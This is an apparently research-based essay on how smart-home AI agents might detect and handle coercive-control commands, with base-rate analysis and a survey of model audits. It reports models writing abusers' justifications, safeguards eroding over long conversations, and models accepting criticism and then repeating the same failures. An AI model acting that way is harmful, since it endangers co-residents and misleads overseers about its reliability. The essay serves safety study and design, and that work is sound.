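The right response to a command can depend on whether anyone is in the room. *PromptShield Home* (2026), a small test for smart-home agents, includes pairs of scenes that differ in one important fact, such as whether a room is empty or occupied. Only one of its 19 scenarios involves occupants in conflict, and the correct response there is to ask the user or block the command. But asking the user won't settle the conflict if the user is part of it. A motion sensor also can't show whether the person in the bedroom is the user or the user's partner.

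It is harder for an agent to establish that another person agrees to a command than that the person is present. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the consent of the person who delegates a task does not make it legitimate to change another person's world. The other person's consent may not be enough either. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) opens with a woman whose partner tracks her phone. She has stopped arguing and asks an AI assistant to help her write the letter he wants, in which she promises to keep sharing her location. If an agent asked her whether she agreed to the tracking, she might well say yes.

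An agent can often tell from the request itself whether the user wants to hide something from another person in the home or stop them from overriding a setting. Cooling a bedroom to 18°C does much less harm if the person in it can turn the dial back, so a second command that locks the dial is more worrying than the first. Both signals can have innocent explanations, such as planning a surprise party or keeping a toddler from changing the thermostat.

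Repetition and timing matter because coercive control is a pattern. eSafety warns that it can be hard to recognise at first, especially when the person responsible uses everyday devices. An agent that can read a device's history could find that the heating has switched off every evening within minutes of one person coming home, but it would miss this if it saw only today's conversation. If someone asks for an automation that starts when a particular phone arrives, the agent can see from the request that the action is tied to a person's arrival, but people also use this trigger to turn on the hall light for themselves.

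A stated harmful purpose is much stronger evidence than a stated harmless one. In an example from Claude's constitution, Claude should help someone who asks how to whittle a knife, but not someone who asks how to whittle one to kill their sister. Similarly, "lock the door so she can't leave me" gives an agent a strong reason to refuse, while the explanation in "lock the door, she sleepwalks" could be true or false.

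*Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) brings together seven studies of 152 people in programmes for abusive partners. Many said they had misused technology in the heat of the moment or to protect the survivor from further harm. An agent that accepts protection as a reason would therefore be accepting a reason that abusers often give. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* adds that people discover which explanations work and tell others, so in the long run an agent can trust only signals that are hard to fake. An agent could look for such signals in months of device history, which is harder to fake than a stated reason.

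### Why most warnings would be wrong

Suppose agents carry out a million household commands, and one in a thousand is abusive. Suppose also that a detector using one of the signals above catches 90% of the abusive commands and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Nobody knows what share of commands is actually abusive.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million commands are abusive, and a detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless commands, which is 19,980. Of its 20,880 flags, 900 are correct, or about 4%.

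The detector produces so many false alarms because it checks so many harmless commands, not because it is especially inaccurate. A family that gives its agent 20 commands a day would get nearly three false alarms a week and would probably soon stop reading them.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of abuse. If one command in a hundred were abusive, about 31% of flags would be correct. If one in ten thousand were, less than 0.5% would be. Even in an abusive household, most commands are probably ordinary, because a person who misuses the heating also uses the system for routine tasks such as turning on the kitchen light.

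A good test result can be misleading if abusive requests are rarer in homes than in the test. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested a filter that checks an agent's answers and replaces harmful ones. They wrote 110 requests about relationships, half from people trying to manipulate someone and half from people seeking help. In the main experiment, the filter had a label showing which kind of person was asking, which an agent in a home would not have. Without the labels, it intervened for 38 of the 55 manipulators and one of the 55 people seeking help, so 97% of its interventions were correct. If it intervened at the same rates but only one request in a thousand came from a manipulator, about 4% of its interventions would be correct. One false alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and the requests were for advice and messages, not device commands.

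People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Three annotators judged a sample of 60 answers for Tan and colleagues. Pairs of annotators agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer helped a manipulator, but much of that agreement could be chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. A detector trained on such judgements would learn from uncertain labels.

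### Combining signals

A second signal could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, the two are independent, and the agent acts only when both flag a command. The second signal would then flag 90% of the 900 abusive commands that the first flagged, or 810, and 2% of the 19,980 harmless ones, or about 400. About 67% of the commands flagged by both would be abusive, but the agent would miss 190 abusive commands instead of 100.

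The two signals are independent here if, among harmless commands, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and, among abusive commands, detection by the first does not make detection by the second more likely.

Signals from the same household are seldom independent. In a couple with a new baby, for example, one parent might be away for work, check the nursery camera at night, change the temperature whenever the baby wakes, and keep the thermostat locked because an older child plays with it. An agent would see someone repeatedly operating devices remotely, at night, in an occupied room, with timing that follows another person's movements and a dial that doesn't work. These four or five apparent warnings all have the same innocent cause.

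Suppose half the harmless commands that trigger the first signal also trigger the second. Each signal is still as accurate on its own, but using both is hardly better than using one.

| | Abusive commands flagged | Harmless commands flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Two independent signals | 810 | About 400 | 67% |
| Two overlapping signals (assuming 855 abusive commands set off both) | 855 | 9,990 | 8% |

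Signals can also overlap because they come from the same source. If the requester tells the agent that his wife is out, that she agreed and that he wants to save energy, all three reassuring claims depend on his word. A sensor can cause the same problem. If the agent uses her phone to locate her and she leaves it at home, the agent may be wrong about both where she is and whether a command followed her movements.

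A harmless bedtime routine that sets off the detector on Monday will probably set it off on Tuesday too, so another night of the same behaviour is not fresh evidence of abuse. One such routine could produce hundreds of false alarms a year. Evidence from outside the household, such as a court order, is more likely to be independent, but an agent will rarely have it.

### When both people claim to be the victim

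A woman whose husband is violent might ask an agent to change the front-door code and remove his access, and explain why. A violent man could make the same request about his wife, falsely claiming that she is violent.

Several signs of abuse also appear when a survivor protects herself. She is removing someone's override, and she hides it from him because telling him could be dangerous. She may make the change while he is at work and use a camera to watch for him. Brookfield, Fyson and Goulden (2025), in *The things we're complaining about, we're providing as well*, interviewed professionals and survivors in the UK and found that survivors protect themselves after a separation with the same doorbells, cameras and tracking apps that abusers use. A detector built from abuse cases could therefore flag survivors more often than most people.

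Police have the same difficulty, even though they can visit the house and question both people. In the Australian state of Victoria, police estimate that about 12% of partner-violence reports that name a woman as the alleged aggressor do so wrongly. The Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor's *Misidentification is a significant issue that has enormous consequences* gives this figure and describes abusers who deliberately make the first complaint.

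The Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor (2021) also cites a University of Melbourne review of an earlier period, December 2015 to December 2017, which found misidentification in 48% of reports naming a woman as respondent. Because the periods differ, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In a more recent survey, 83% of family-violence workers said they had seen police make this mistake (SBS, *Family violence workers say Victoria Police misidentifying victim-survivors as perpetrators*), but the survey doesn't show how often it happens.

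Official papers are harder to fake than a story, but they can still support an abuser's request. One woman in the Monitor's report, Amy, called the police after her husband, Dan, assaulted her and blocked her car in. She didn't mention the assault because she was afraid of provoking him. Dan claimed that she had assaulted him, and the police issued a safety notice against her and removed her from the house. If Dan had then asked an agent to change the door code, he could have shown it a genuine police document.

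An agent that hears only one side of a conversation can't reliably work out which of two people is telling the truth. But it may be able to consider the parts of the request separately. Removing the login of someone who has moved out stops them from turning off the heating without leaving them homeless. Changing the door code could leave someone homeless if they still live there. The home's device history might show who has been sleeping there, but a survivor who has fled to a shelter would look the same in it as an ex who has moved out.

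### Carers, parents and landlords

Someone caring for a relative with dementia may have a good reason to lock the door. Alzheimer's Society's *Supporting a person with dementia who walks about* advises carers never to lock a person in alone, because the person could fall, be caught in a fire, or panic and get hurt trying to get out. If somebody else is in the house, a carer may want to lock the doors, for example because of a busy road nearby, but a person with the capacity to make decisions needs to consent first.

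An agent can ask a fairly clear question, whether anyone else is at home, and partly check the answer against sensors. It can't check whether a relative there has dementia or whether the requester is their carer.

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court complicated the question of consent by overruling Cheshire West, its own 2014 decision on when care arrangements deprive someone of their liberty. According to a passage quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), courts should consider many factors, including how long a restriction lasts, its effects and, in some cases, its purpose. Someone who lacks legal capacity may still understand their situation well enough to accept it, and courts should respect that, but they shouldn't assume consent if there is serious doubt.

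Clement and Gannon (2026) explain that the judgment interprets a human right against confinement for which the state is responsible. It therefore doesn't directly govern a son who locks his mother's door. But the court's factors are similar to the signals an agent might use, and the judges acknowledged that the assessment is difficult even with far more evidence than an agent would have.

A parent usually has some authority over a teenager, and may reasonably want to know if a 13-year-old opens the front door at two in the morning. An alert for every movement of a 17-year-old is harder to justify. The agent may also know the person being monitored only as a name on a phone, which could be the name of the requester's wife. ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* reports that stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone's phone, is often sold as a way to "monitor children",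 so a parent's reason is also a common cover for abuse. Concealment may be a more useful sign of abuse than the monitoring itself, since a parent can usually tell a teenager about an alert without making it useless.

The landlord's case is easier in one respect, because the landlord doesn't live in the home. A landlord may need to heat an empty flat to stop the pipes from freezing, or change the code between tenants. Once somebody lives there, it is reasonable to require the tenant's agreement to changes. Sun and colleagues' list of harmful requests includes using smart controls to illegally harass a tenant into paying rent. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an agent should not be able to do anything that would be illegal for its user, although the law is sometimes ambiguous or doesn't address the situation. This rule would cover the landlord if the agent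 knew that the flat had a tenant. It would help less in an argument between two people who share a home.

### An argument about the heating

A couple disagree about the heating. He wants 17°C because the last bill was high, and she wants 21°C because she works from home. He asks an agent to turn the heating down every morning, and she turns it up again at the dial.

The agent sees repeated commands that affect someone who is present and clearly doesn't agree. Stephenson and colleagues' Intended Use cases can look like this, but so do many ordinary households. The bill is a plausible reason for the commands, and the agent could check the bill if it had access to the energy account. That would confirm that heating costs money, but not that he is giving the commands to save it.

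It matters more what happens after she turns the dial. If he asks the agent to set it back to 17°C, they are still having the same argument. If he asks it to lock the thermostat, only he can win. A drop to 17°C only in the room where she works, on days after they have quarrelled, would also be a bad sign, though the agent would have to know about the quarrels. It seems sensible for an agent to carry out the first request and refuse the lock. This doesn't require it to decide who is right about the bill, or whether he is abusive. (A minimum safe temperature is a separate question, since it would apply even if they both wanted the room colder.)

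### Responses short of refusal

An agent has options besides obeying or refusing. Each response can be wrong in two ways, and the mistakes harm different people.

| Response | Cost if the request was harmless | Cost if it was abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a milder version | The requester doesn't get what they asked for | The other person suffers less, but still suffers |
| Ask the requester | A delay, and irritation if it happens often | The requester lies, and learns which answers work |
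| Require the other person's agreement | Nothing happens while they are asleep or out of reach; an abuser can block a survivor's request | The requester puts pressure on them to agree |
| Tell the other person | A spoiled surprise, or a survivor's plan revealed to an abuser | They know, but may be unable to undo it |
| Decline | A household task goes undone; a survivor stays exposed | The requester may use the app instead |

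Carrying out a milder version of a request can work for temperatures. An agent asked to set a bedroom to 14°C could set it to 17°C and say so, since the constitution warns Claude against giving people a weaker version of what they asked for without telling them. If asked to lock someone in, an agent could instead offer an alert when the door opens. This could be a real improvement for someone with dementia, who could still go out, but it would let a controlling partner monitor a woman instead of confining her.

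Asking a question takes little time and might make an angry person reconsider. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Anthropic treats unnecessary questions about simple tasks as a fault. An agent that asked "Is anyone else in the room?" before every change to the lights would be too annoying to use, but the same question seems reasonable before locking a door for a user in another city.

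Requiring the other person's agreement is technically possible. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system that finds conflicts between a home's automations and suggests repairs. The software blocks the language model from making a change until the user approves it, but it doesn't require approval from the other people the automation affects. A system that did would need to identify them and reach them through a channel the requester doesn't control. It could also record consent from someone who was afraid to refuse.

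Telling the other person about a change of access is usually less of a burden than waiting for their agreement, but it can be dangerous when the requester is the survivor. IAPP's *Privacy professionals need to be aware of tech abuse* explains that American survivors have a legal right to leave a phone plan they share with an abuser, but the phone company might reveal that they are planning to leave by contacting the account owner about the request. An agent that announced every change of access could cause the same harm.

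The earlier calculation helps to decide when an agent should refuse. With one signal, an agent that declined every flagged command would refuse about 22 harmless commands for each abusive one. This is justified only if the abusive commands would, on average, do more than 22 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. A command to a bedroom lamp probably wouldn't, unless the lamp has been flashing all night, but a command that would trap somebody in a house easily could. With two independent signals, the agent would make only about one unnecessary refusal for every two correct ones, so refusing would be justified for much less serious harm.

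The constitution takes a similar approach. Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If the possible harm is serious enough, it should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would cause it. But it can help with a request that could do only a little harm, even if most of the senders mean badly. Anthropic adds that Claude isn't the last line of defence, because it can rely on the company and the businesses that use Claude to have their own safeguards. This is less reassuring in a home, where the main safeguard is often a login that the abuser has. Anthropic also argues that a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result, which seems fair to the agent but doesn't undo the harm to the victim.

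### The privacy objection

An agent has to learn a lot about the people in a home to use most of these signals, including who sleeps where, when each person comes and goes, and whether one keeps undoing the other's changes. It would also need to know when people argue to judge whether the heating goes off after arguments. Together, this information forms a profile of a relationship, and people who live with the agent's user may never have agreed to it.

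An abusive administrator could also read it, including any suspicions the agent had recorded about him. eSafety notes that perpetrators have secretly logged in to the online accounts behind smart devices and used the sensitive data stored there.

A wrong suspicion can also cause harm, especially if it spreads. In Victoria, agencies can share information about people accused of family violence, so if police wrongly record a woman as the aggressor, other agencies may treat her as one too. The Monitor's report describes how such mistakes affect custody, housing and work. An agent's suspicions would not have these effects if they were never shared outside the home, but the company could come under pressure to report them.

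A profile that the husband can read gives more information to someone who may already have too much. One reply is that respect for privacy has protected abusers too. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) describes how people long treated violence between partners as a private matter, which kept it from outside scrutiny. But showing the husband a profile doesn't provide that scrutiny.

The platforms already store much of this information, such as a thermostat's temperature history, but an agent would have to use those records to draw a new conclusion about somebody's marriage. A company could reduce the danger by keeping the analysis on a device in the home, deleting it quickly and hiding the conclusions from every resident, although hiding them would also keep them from the person who needs help.

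An agent doesn't need most of the profile. It can refuse to lock a thermostat that someone else is using, or ask who is at home before it locks a door remotely, without storing anything about the couple. These checks depend on what the command does, so they apply equally to a loving husband and a violent one. They would still miss someone who turns the heating down a little every evening just as his partner comes home, because no single command looks unusual. An agent could catch that only by monitoring both of them. The protection seems too small to justify that surveillance when warnings are as unreliable as those in the example.

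## How language models respond to requests to control another person

An agent may recognise an abusive command and still carry it out. Most of the evidence on whether language models decline such commands comes from tests of what they write, in which researchers ask a model for a message, a letter or some advice, then judge the answer. Few of these tests give the model a device to operate.

### Requests from the person doing the controlling

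*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises an experiment from *AI-facilitated Coercive Control* (Kim, Ristenpart and Dell, 2026). The researchers wrote four scenarios in which someone uses a conversational AI against another person, for example to produce verbal abuse or material for gaslighting, and tried them on commercial products. The white paper *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support* identifies the products as Gemini and ChatGPT, and reports that they refused straightforward requests for harmful content. But the safeguards weakened over longer exchanges.

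Kim's experiment used speculative scenarios and shows that a model's first refusal may not be final. Kim describes kinds of weakness but doesn't say how often each occurred. A long conversation doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models became safer after 20 ordinary tasks, perhaps because nobody was using those tasks to wear down a refusal.

Tan and colleagues sent their 110 requests about relationships to Llama 3.2, a small model running on a local computer through OpenClaw, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. With no extra protection, Llama 3.2 helped with 38 of the 55 requests to manipulate someone. A general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 33. When the researchers added their filter, which looks for tactics such as isolating someone or making them dependent, GPT-4o mini found no harmful answers.

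Finding zero harmful answers after filtering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter relies on the judge's own scores. If the judge rates an answer as harmful, the filter replaces it with a short refusal, which the judge is unlikely to call harmful. A different judge model also found no harmful answers after filtering, which is somewhat reassuring. But the sample is small. By the method the researchers use for their margins of error, zero harmful answers in 55 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.5%.

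When one user asked how to regain control of a conversation with someone who was pulling away, the filtered answer avoided open coercion but mistakenly accepted, in part, that control was a reasonable aim. In a separate run without labels showing who was asking, a person wanted to know whether a chat partner was manipulating them, and the filter wrongly blocked the answer because it explained how isolation works.

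### Partners and strangers

A larger test suggests that models protect an abuser's partner less well than a stranger. For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, researchers at the University of Barcelona sent 1,600 requests to each of six systems in December 2025. Each request was for a short message, in the abuser's voice, justifying something he was doing to a woman, such as tracking or threatening her. They varied the relationship, the act, what she had consented to and how strongly she had resisted.

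Four systems, from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Google, refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT and Claude refused most of them, but their failures to refuse were concentrated in requests involving partners.

| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, all requests | 91.1% | 96.6% |
| Complied when the woman was a wife or live-in partner | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Complied when she was a stranger | 3.4% | 0.3% |
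| Increase in compliance when only the relationship changed | 4.4 times | 10.8 times |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with 300 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair differed only in whether they called the woman something like "my wife" or something like "a stranger". The researchers drew more of the pairs from situations in which the systems had already failed, so the ratios measure the effect of the label, not how often a system would fail in ordinary use.

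The researchers also counted an answer as compliance even if it came with a warning. This seems right, since the user still gets the message, but it matters for Claude's results because 43 of its 54 failures included a warning. In these answers, Claude typically admitted that the behaviour was wrong, then described it as openness or care between partners, and ended with the justification the user had asked for.

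Thirty-seven of Claude's 54 failures involved tracking or monitoring. This weakness is a particular problem for a household agent because it can access cameras and location data, and most of the people it can affect are the user's family or housemates. An average failure rate that includes requests about strangers would make such an agent look safer than it is.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, they opened each request with a statement that it was being assessed under the EU directive on violence against women, and all six systems refused almost every request. But the statement also warned that supporting such violence would count as harmful, which comes close to telling them to refuse. A platform could add a similar statement to every conversation, though it would need to check that harmless requests were still answered.

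Criticising the systems afterwards had no lasting effect. ChatGPT and Claude accepted the criticism every time, but when the researchers repeated the requests in new conversations the same day, Claude again complied with 52 of its 54 and ChatGPT with 137 of its 142. A week later, Claude complied with all 54 and ChatGPT with 140. An agent that admits a mistake may therefore repeat it in a later conversation.

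A person refused by one system can also try another. This becomes easier as home platforms open to outside agents, because the requester chooses which model to connect. A strict model then protects other residents only as long as the requester keeps using it.

### When the person being controlled asks for help

*Same violence, different answer* tested how models respond to the person being controlled. The Barcelona team wrote as a woman whose partner tracks her phone and who wants help with a letter accepting the blame. They prepared eight versions of the request in each of nine languages and sent each one to seven systems seven times in June 2026, which produced 3,528 answers. They recorded whether the system declined to write the letter, and whether it called the tracking a form of control, challenged her self-blame and affirmed her right to decide.

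GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in every language. The other five varied a lot.

| Language | Declined the letter, all seven systems | Declined, the five that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 83% | 76% |
| English | 79% | 70% |
| Catalan | 72% | 61% |
| Russian | 68% | 55% |
| French | 66% | 52% |
| Arabic | 64% | 50% |
| Spanish | 62% | 47% |
| Hindi | 54% | 36% |
| Chinese | 43% | 20% |

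Only the Chinese and Hindi figures differ reliably from the English one. A shortage of training text doesn't explain the pattern, since far more text is available in Chinese than in Catalan. The two Chinese-made systems declined least often in Chinese. DeepSeek declined 2% of the time in Chinese and 84% in English, and Qwen declined 25% and 96%. The researchers can't tell whether less safety training in Chinese or something else is responsible.

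The partner's excuse mattered in some languages. In Hindi, when he said he wanted to keep her safe, 83% of answers from the five systems that varied described the tracking as control, compared with only 40% when he said an ex had cheated on him. In English, no excuse made a reliable difference. Across the nine languages, the five systems declined slightly more often when the woman added that he couldn't eat or sleep (56% of the time, compared with 48% when she didn't).

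The audit used one scripted situation and a single message each time. The researchers also assumed that declining to write the letter is the right response. They argue that a good answer leaves the woman free to reject the advice, but they did not formally consult survivors, and some women may need the letter to get through the evening safely. The problem would be harder for an agent if the woman asked it to turn on location sharing, because refusing might expose her to his anger and complying would show him where she is.

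Advice for people who already recognise the abuse has been poor as well. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on questions collected from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora. Experts rated 268 answers to questions from people seeking help and found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

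Many of the errors occurred because the models treated the abuser as a stranger. They advised people who lived with their abuser to secure the Wi-Fi, and people who shared accounts with their abuser to change the passwords. When people asked how someone might be monitoring them, the models sometimes left out connected devices and hidden recorders. The experts also marked 80 answers for failing to warn that making changes could provoke the abuser.

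Survivors could not easily spot the bad answers. In a survey, 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse rated how confident they would feel about following the advice. Aimee got the highest confidence score of the four models, although experts had rated 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four. Across all the models, survivors rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the rest, but only 22 answers were rated perfect.

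The safety scores for Ruth and Aimee may be too harsh. To stop these chatbots from asking questions first, the researchers told them that the user was safe and that the advice would not put her at risk. These assurances may have made the chatbots less likely to include warnings. All four models are also old now, and the researchers did not test any that reason at length before answering.

The same study included questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as requests for spyware. All four models helped with some of them, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two thirds. But the researchers either introduced the user as a victim of abuse or used a chatbot designed for victims, so the results don't show how the models would treat someone who asked without that context. They show that a model may not check whether a question fits a user who is presented as a victim.

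### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit some of this behaviour in their usage policies. Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2025, forbids tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without their consent. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid threats, intimidation and harassment, as well as unauthorised monitoring or profiling of people's private information.

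None of these provisions mentions locks, thermostats or cars. They cover surveillance fairly clearly, so an agent that reported a partner's movements to someone without her consent would probably break both companies' rules. They are less clear about turning down her heating, which could count as harassment or intimidation, but only if someone knows why or how often it happened.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and says Claude should consider people who aren't giving it instructions. It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as more serious than harm that happens through another person's free choice, and sets a higher standard for what Claude does without being told to.

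Both distinctions apply in a home. If Claude explains how to lock a thermostat, the user still has to decide to do it, whereas if Claude sends the command, it has locked the thermostat itself. If a man asks an agent to "make sure she stays in tonight" and it locks the door, the agent chose that method. By Anthropic's own standard, Claude should therefore be more careful when it operates a home than when it talks about one, though whether it is needs to be tested.

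### Why refusing in text does not establish refusing in action

A request for a threatening message gives a model most of the evidence it needs to recognize abuse, because the threat has to appear in the answer. Setting a bedroom to 14°C can also be abusive, but the tool call contains no threat, so a model that has learned to avoid producing abusive language might not detect the abuse.

An agent can also divide the work into steps that each look harmless. For example, it can check who is at home, read the thermostat, change the target temperature and schedule the same change for the next day. Tan and colleagues make this point about manipulation, where remembering someone's weakness and scheduling a follow-up message can each look ordinary. Their filter examines only the finished text, and they leave tool calls, stored memories and sent messages to future work.

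Somebody can read an abusive draft and decide not to send it, but a command takes effect when the device receives it. If an agent locks the door before it detects the abuse and then writes that it can't help, a judge who reads only the reply would record a refusal.

The language audit suggests that correctly identifying control may not change what a model does. When the partner's only stated reason was affection, the five systems whose answers varied described the tracking as control in 60% of Chinese answers and 64% of English ones. Across all versions of the request, they declined to write the letter 20% of the time in Chinese and 70% in English. In Chinese, they often described the tracking as control but still wrote the letter.

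The high compliance rates in the text tests don't establish that agents would carry out the equivalent commands, either. A model might write a cruel message because it treats the request as fiction, but refuse to lock a real door. An agent may also be able to detect that someone is in the room, which a chatbot can't.

Researchers have known for some time that they need to test actions separately. AgentHarm, a 2025 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gave models simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Several leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks without being tricked into it. Those models are now out of date, but the method still applies. AgentHarm scored whether a model completed the steps as well as whether it refused.

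Sun and colleagues come closest to testing how models respond to such requests in a home, but their main result combines household requests with requests involving fraud and other unrelated matters, so it can't show how often a model would use a thermostat against someone who lives there.

### What a test in a home would need

A dedicated test could start with a simulated home like the one Seo and colleagues built, but it would need to add a second person who sleeps, moves around, turns dials and tries to leave. The test could then score what happened to that person, such as how cold the room became, whether the door would open and what the requester learned about their movements. The simulator can record most of this directly, so the score would depend less on another model's opinion of what counts as harm.

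A test would need to pair every harmful task with a similar harmless one. An agent asked to cool an occupied bedroom might leave it warm because it refused or because it couldn't find the thermostat, and only refusal would still protect the occupant once the model became more capable. If the same agent can cool an empty bedroom, its failure to cool the occupied one is more likely to be deliberate. The harmless tasks would also reveal an agent that refuses everything. Some of them should be requests from survivors that can resemble abuse, such as removing an ex's access.

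Researchers could measure the gap between a model's judgement and its actions by presenting each situation in three separate conversations. They would ask the model whether the act would harm the other person in the first, ask for instructions in the second, and give it the tools and the request in the third. If a model calls 180 of 200 situations harmful but carries out the command in 45 of those 180, it has acted against its own judgement in 25% of them. Researchers would need both the question and the command to calculate this rate.

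The earlier studies suggest that the test should also compare partners with strangers, repeat refused requests in new conversations, and use several languages. It should include both direct commands and vague requests that leave the means to the agent. An agent that locks the door and adds a warning should fail, for the same reason that the Barcelona researchers counted warnings followed by compliance.

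The test would also have to be large. An agent that passed all 55 harmful tasks in a test could still fail about one time in 15. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 380 harmful tasks, all passed, for each model and each kind of command.

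## Notifying co-residents and keeping a record of agent actions

No matter how well agents learn to refuse abusive commands, some will still reach the devices. The person affected needs to find out in time to respond, and may later have to prove what happened. Agents already report their actions, but only to the requester. A notice would also tell the other people in the home, and an audit log would give them a record to show a caseworker, the police or a court.

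### Who should know, and when

If a family gives its agent 20 commands a day and the system notifies everyone of each one, each person gets 140 notices a week, mostly about things like the kitchen lights. It makes more sense to send notices only about changes that could confine, expose or harm someone other than the person who gave the command.

| Change | Who needs to know | When | How to reach someone without an account |
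|---|---|---|---|
| A camera or microphone starts, or someone watches remotely | Everyone it can see or hear | When it starts, and for as long as it runs | A light on the device, and a sound at the start |
| A remote command locks a door | Everyone inside | Before the door locks | A tone or spoken warning at the door |
| A remote command changes the heating in an occupied room | The people in the room | At the same time | The thermostat's own display |
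| Someone creates an automation for a shared room or another person's bedroom | The people who use the room | Before it first runs | A wall display or a message |
| A person, app or agent gains access to the home | Everyone who lives there | At once | A wall display or a message |

A warning before a door locks gives people a chance to object or leave, but a warning before every change to a lamp would be excessive. For heating, a notice when the setting changes is probably enough, because a room cools slowly and the person in it can turn the dial back.

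A live-in nanny, a visiting grandmother or a child may have no account to notify. A light or sound on the device can alert them without anyone knowing their name or phone number, but only if they are nearby and awake. For example, a person in the next room can miss the light and sound that signal a call through Amazon's Drop In.

A wall display can show a notice until somebody reads it, though visitors and children will see it too. A message can reach a co-resident who is out, but somebody has to enter her phone number first. If the administrator does this, he could enter his own number instead.

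### Three features that many devices lack

eSafety lists three safety features missing from many smart devices. One is an indicator that tells people when a sensor is active, such as a light on a camera. Without it, someone in the room can't distinguish a camera that is off from one that is recording.

Another safeguard is an easy-to-find list of the users and devices that have access. When the list is buried in the settings, as it was for the survivor with the video doorbell, many people would not think to look for it, and some do not have permission to open that page.

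eSafety also wants devices to show when they are linked to other devices, and what data and functions they share. This feature would be the most useful for revealing an agent, because a doorbell looks exactly the same after someone connects it to one. The label would have to be fairly specific. Home Assistant gives AI apps one main address and a separate address for each set of tools. An administrator can make the main address read-only, but the separate addresses never are. "Connected to an AI app" could therefore describe an app that only reads the temperature or one that can perform any action in the house.

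Perpetrators could secretly log in to the online portals behind smart devices partly because the portals often did not alert users to login attempts, according to research by Brown, Harkin and Tanczer that the regulator cites. A login alert would help a woman whose ex gets into her account, but it would do little if her partner owns the account, since he would receive the alert.

### Alerts about unwanted trackers

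Phones already warn people about Bluetooth trackers that belong to somebody else, such as Apple's AirTag. These small tags are made for finding lost keys or luggage. Strangers' phones detect a tag as they pass and report its position to the owner. People have also hidden the tags in coats and cars to follow someone.

A warning about an unknown tracker appears on the phone of the person being followed, even if that person has no account with the tracker's maker. The tracker's owner does not control whether the phone shows it. Most smart-home notices, by contrast, go only to accounts the administrator has set up.

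At first, Android users had to scan for AirTags by hand with the Tracker Detect app. In May 2024, Apple and Google introduced a joint specification for automatic alerts on iPhones and Android phones. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025) lists AirTag, SmartTag, Tile, Chipolo, Eufy and Pebblebee among the trackers that support it.

In *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*, Gerhardt and Fassl (2025) tested the alerts by giving 50 people an active AirTag to carry. All 25 iPhone users received an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android users did. With so few phones, the true Android rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Conditions were close to ideal, since every phone supported the alerts, had the right settings and stayed with the tracker.

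Most tracker alerts arrived after the person being tracked got home. The delay is deliberate, because people pass other people's trackers all day and instant warnings would often be false. But by the time an alert arrives, a stalker may know where the person lives. The same tradeoff would apply in a connected home. If a system waited to see whether a bedroom stayed cold before notifying the person in it, it would send fewer pointless notices, but the person would already be cold when one arrived.

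In a second experiment, 19 people who thought they were in a study of activity tracking unknowingly carried a disguised AirTag. Most received an alert within 24 hours. Many ignored it, according to the full paper, *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* by Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues. One participant mentioned switching off their phone, which would not have stopped the tracker. People who understood the technology usually tried to find the tag and then considered disabling it.

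The alert's wording was partly to blame. It states that an AirTag is moving with the person and that its owner can see its location, but doesn't mention stalking. Gerhardt and Fassl suggest that companies may want to avoid associating their products with stalking. The participants also had to find an AirTag hidden in the boot of a car, and many struggled to hear its faint chirp. Several thought the task would have been much harder for someone with poor hearing or sight.

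A notice in a home should use ordinary words. "Climate device updated" would mean little to most people. A better notice would give the cause, the effect and how to reverse it: "Tom's AI assistant lowered your bedroom from 20°C to 14°C. Turn the dial to change it back."

Other researchers have found weaknesses in tracker alerts. Turk and Hutchings (2024), in *Stop Following Me!*, found problems with the availability, usability and effectiveness of anti-stalking features. Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026), in *AirCatch*, describe these defences as uneven, often unable to work across brands, and sometimes slow in crowded places.

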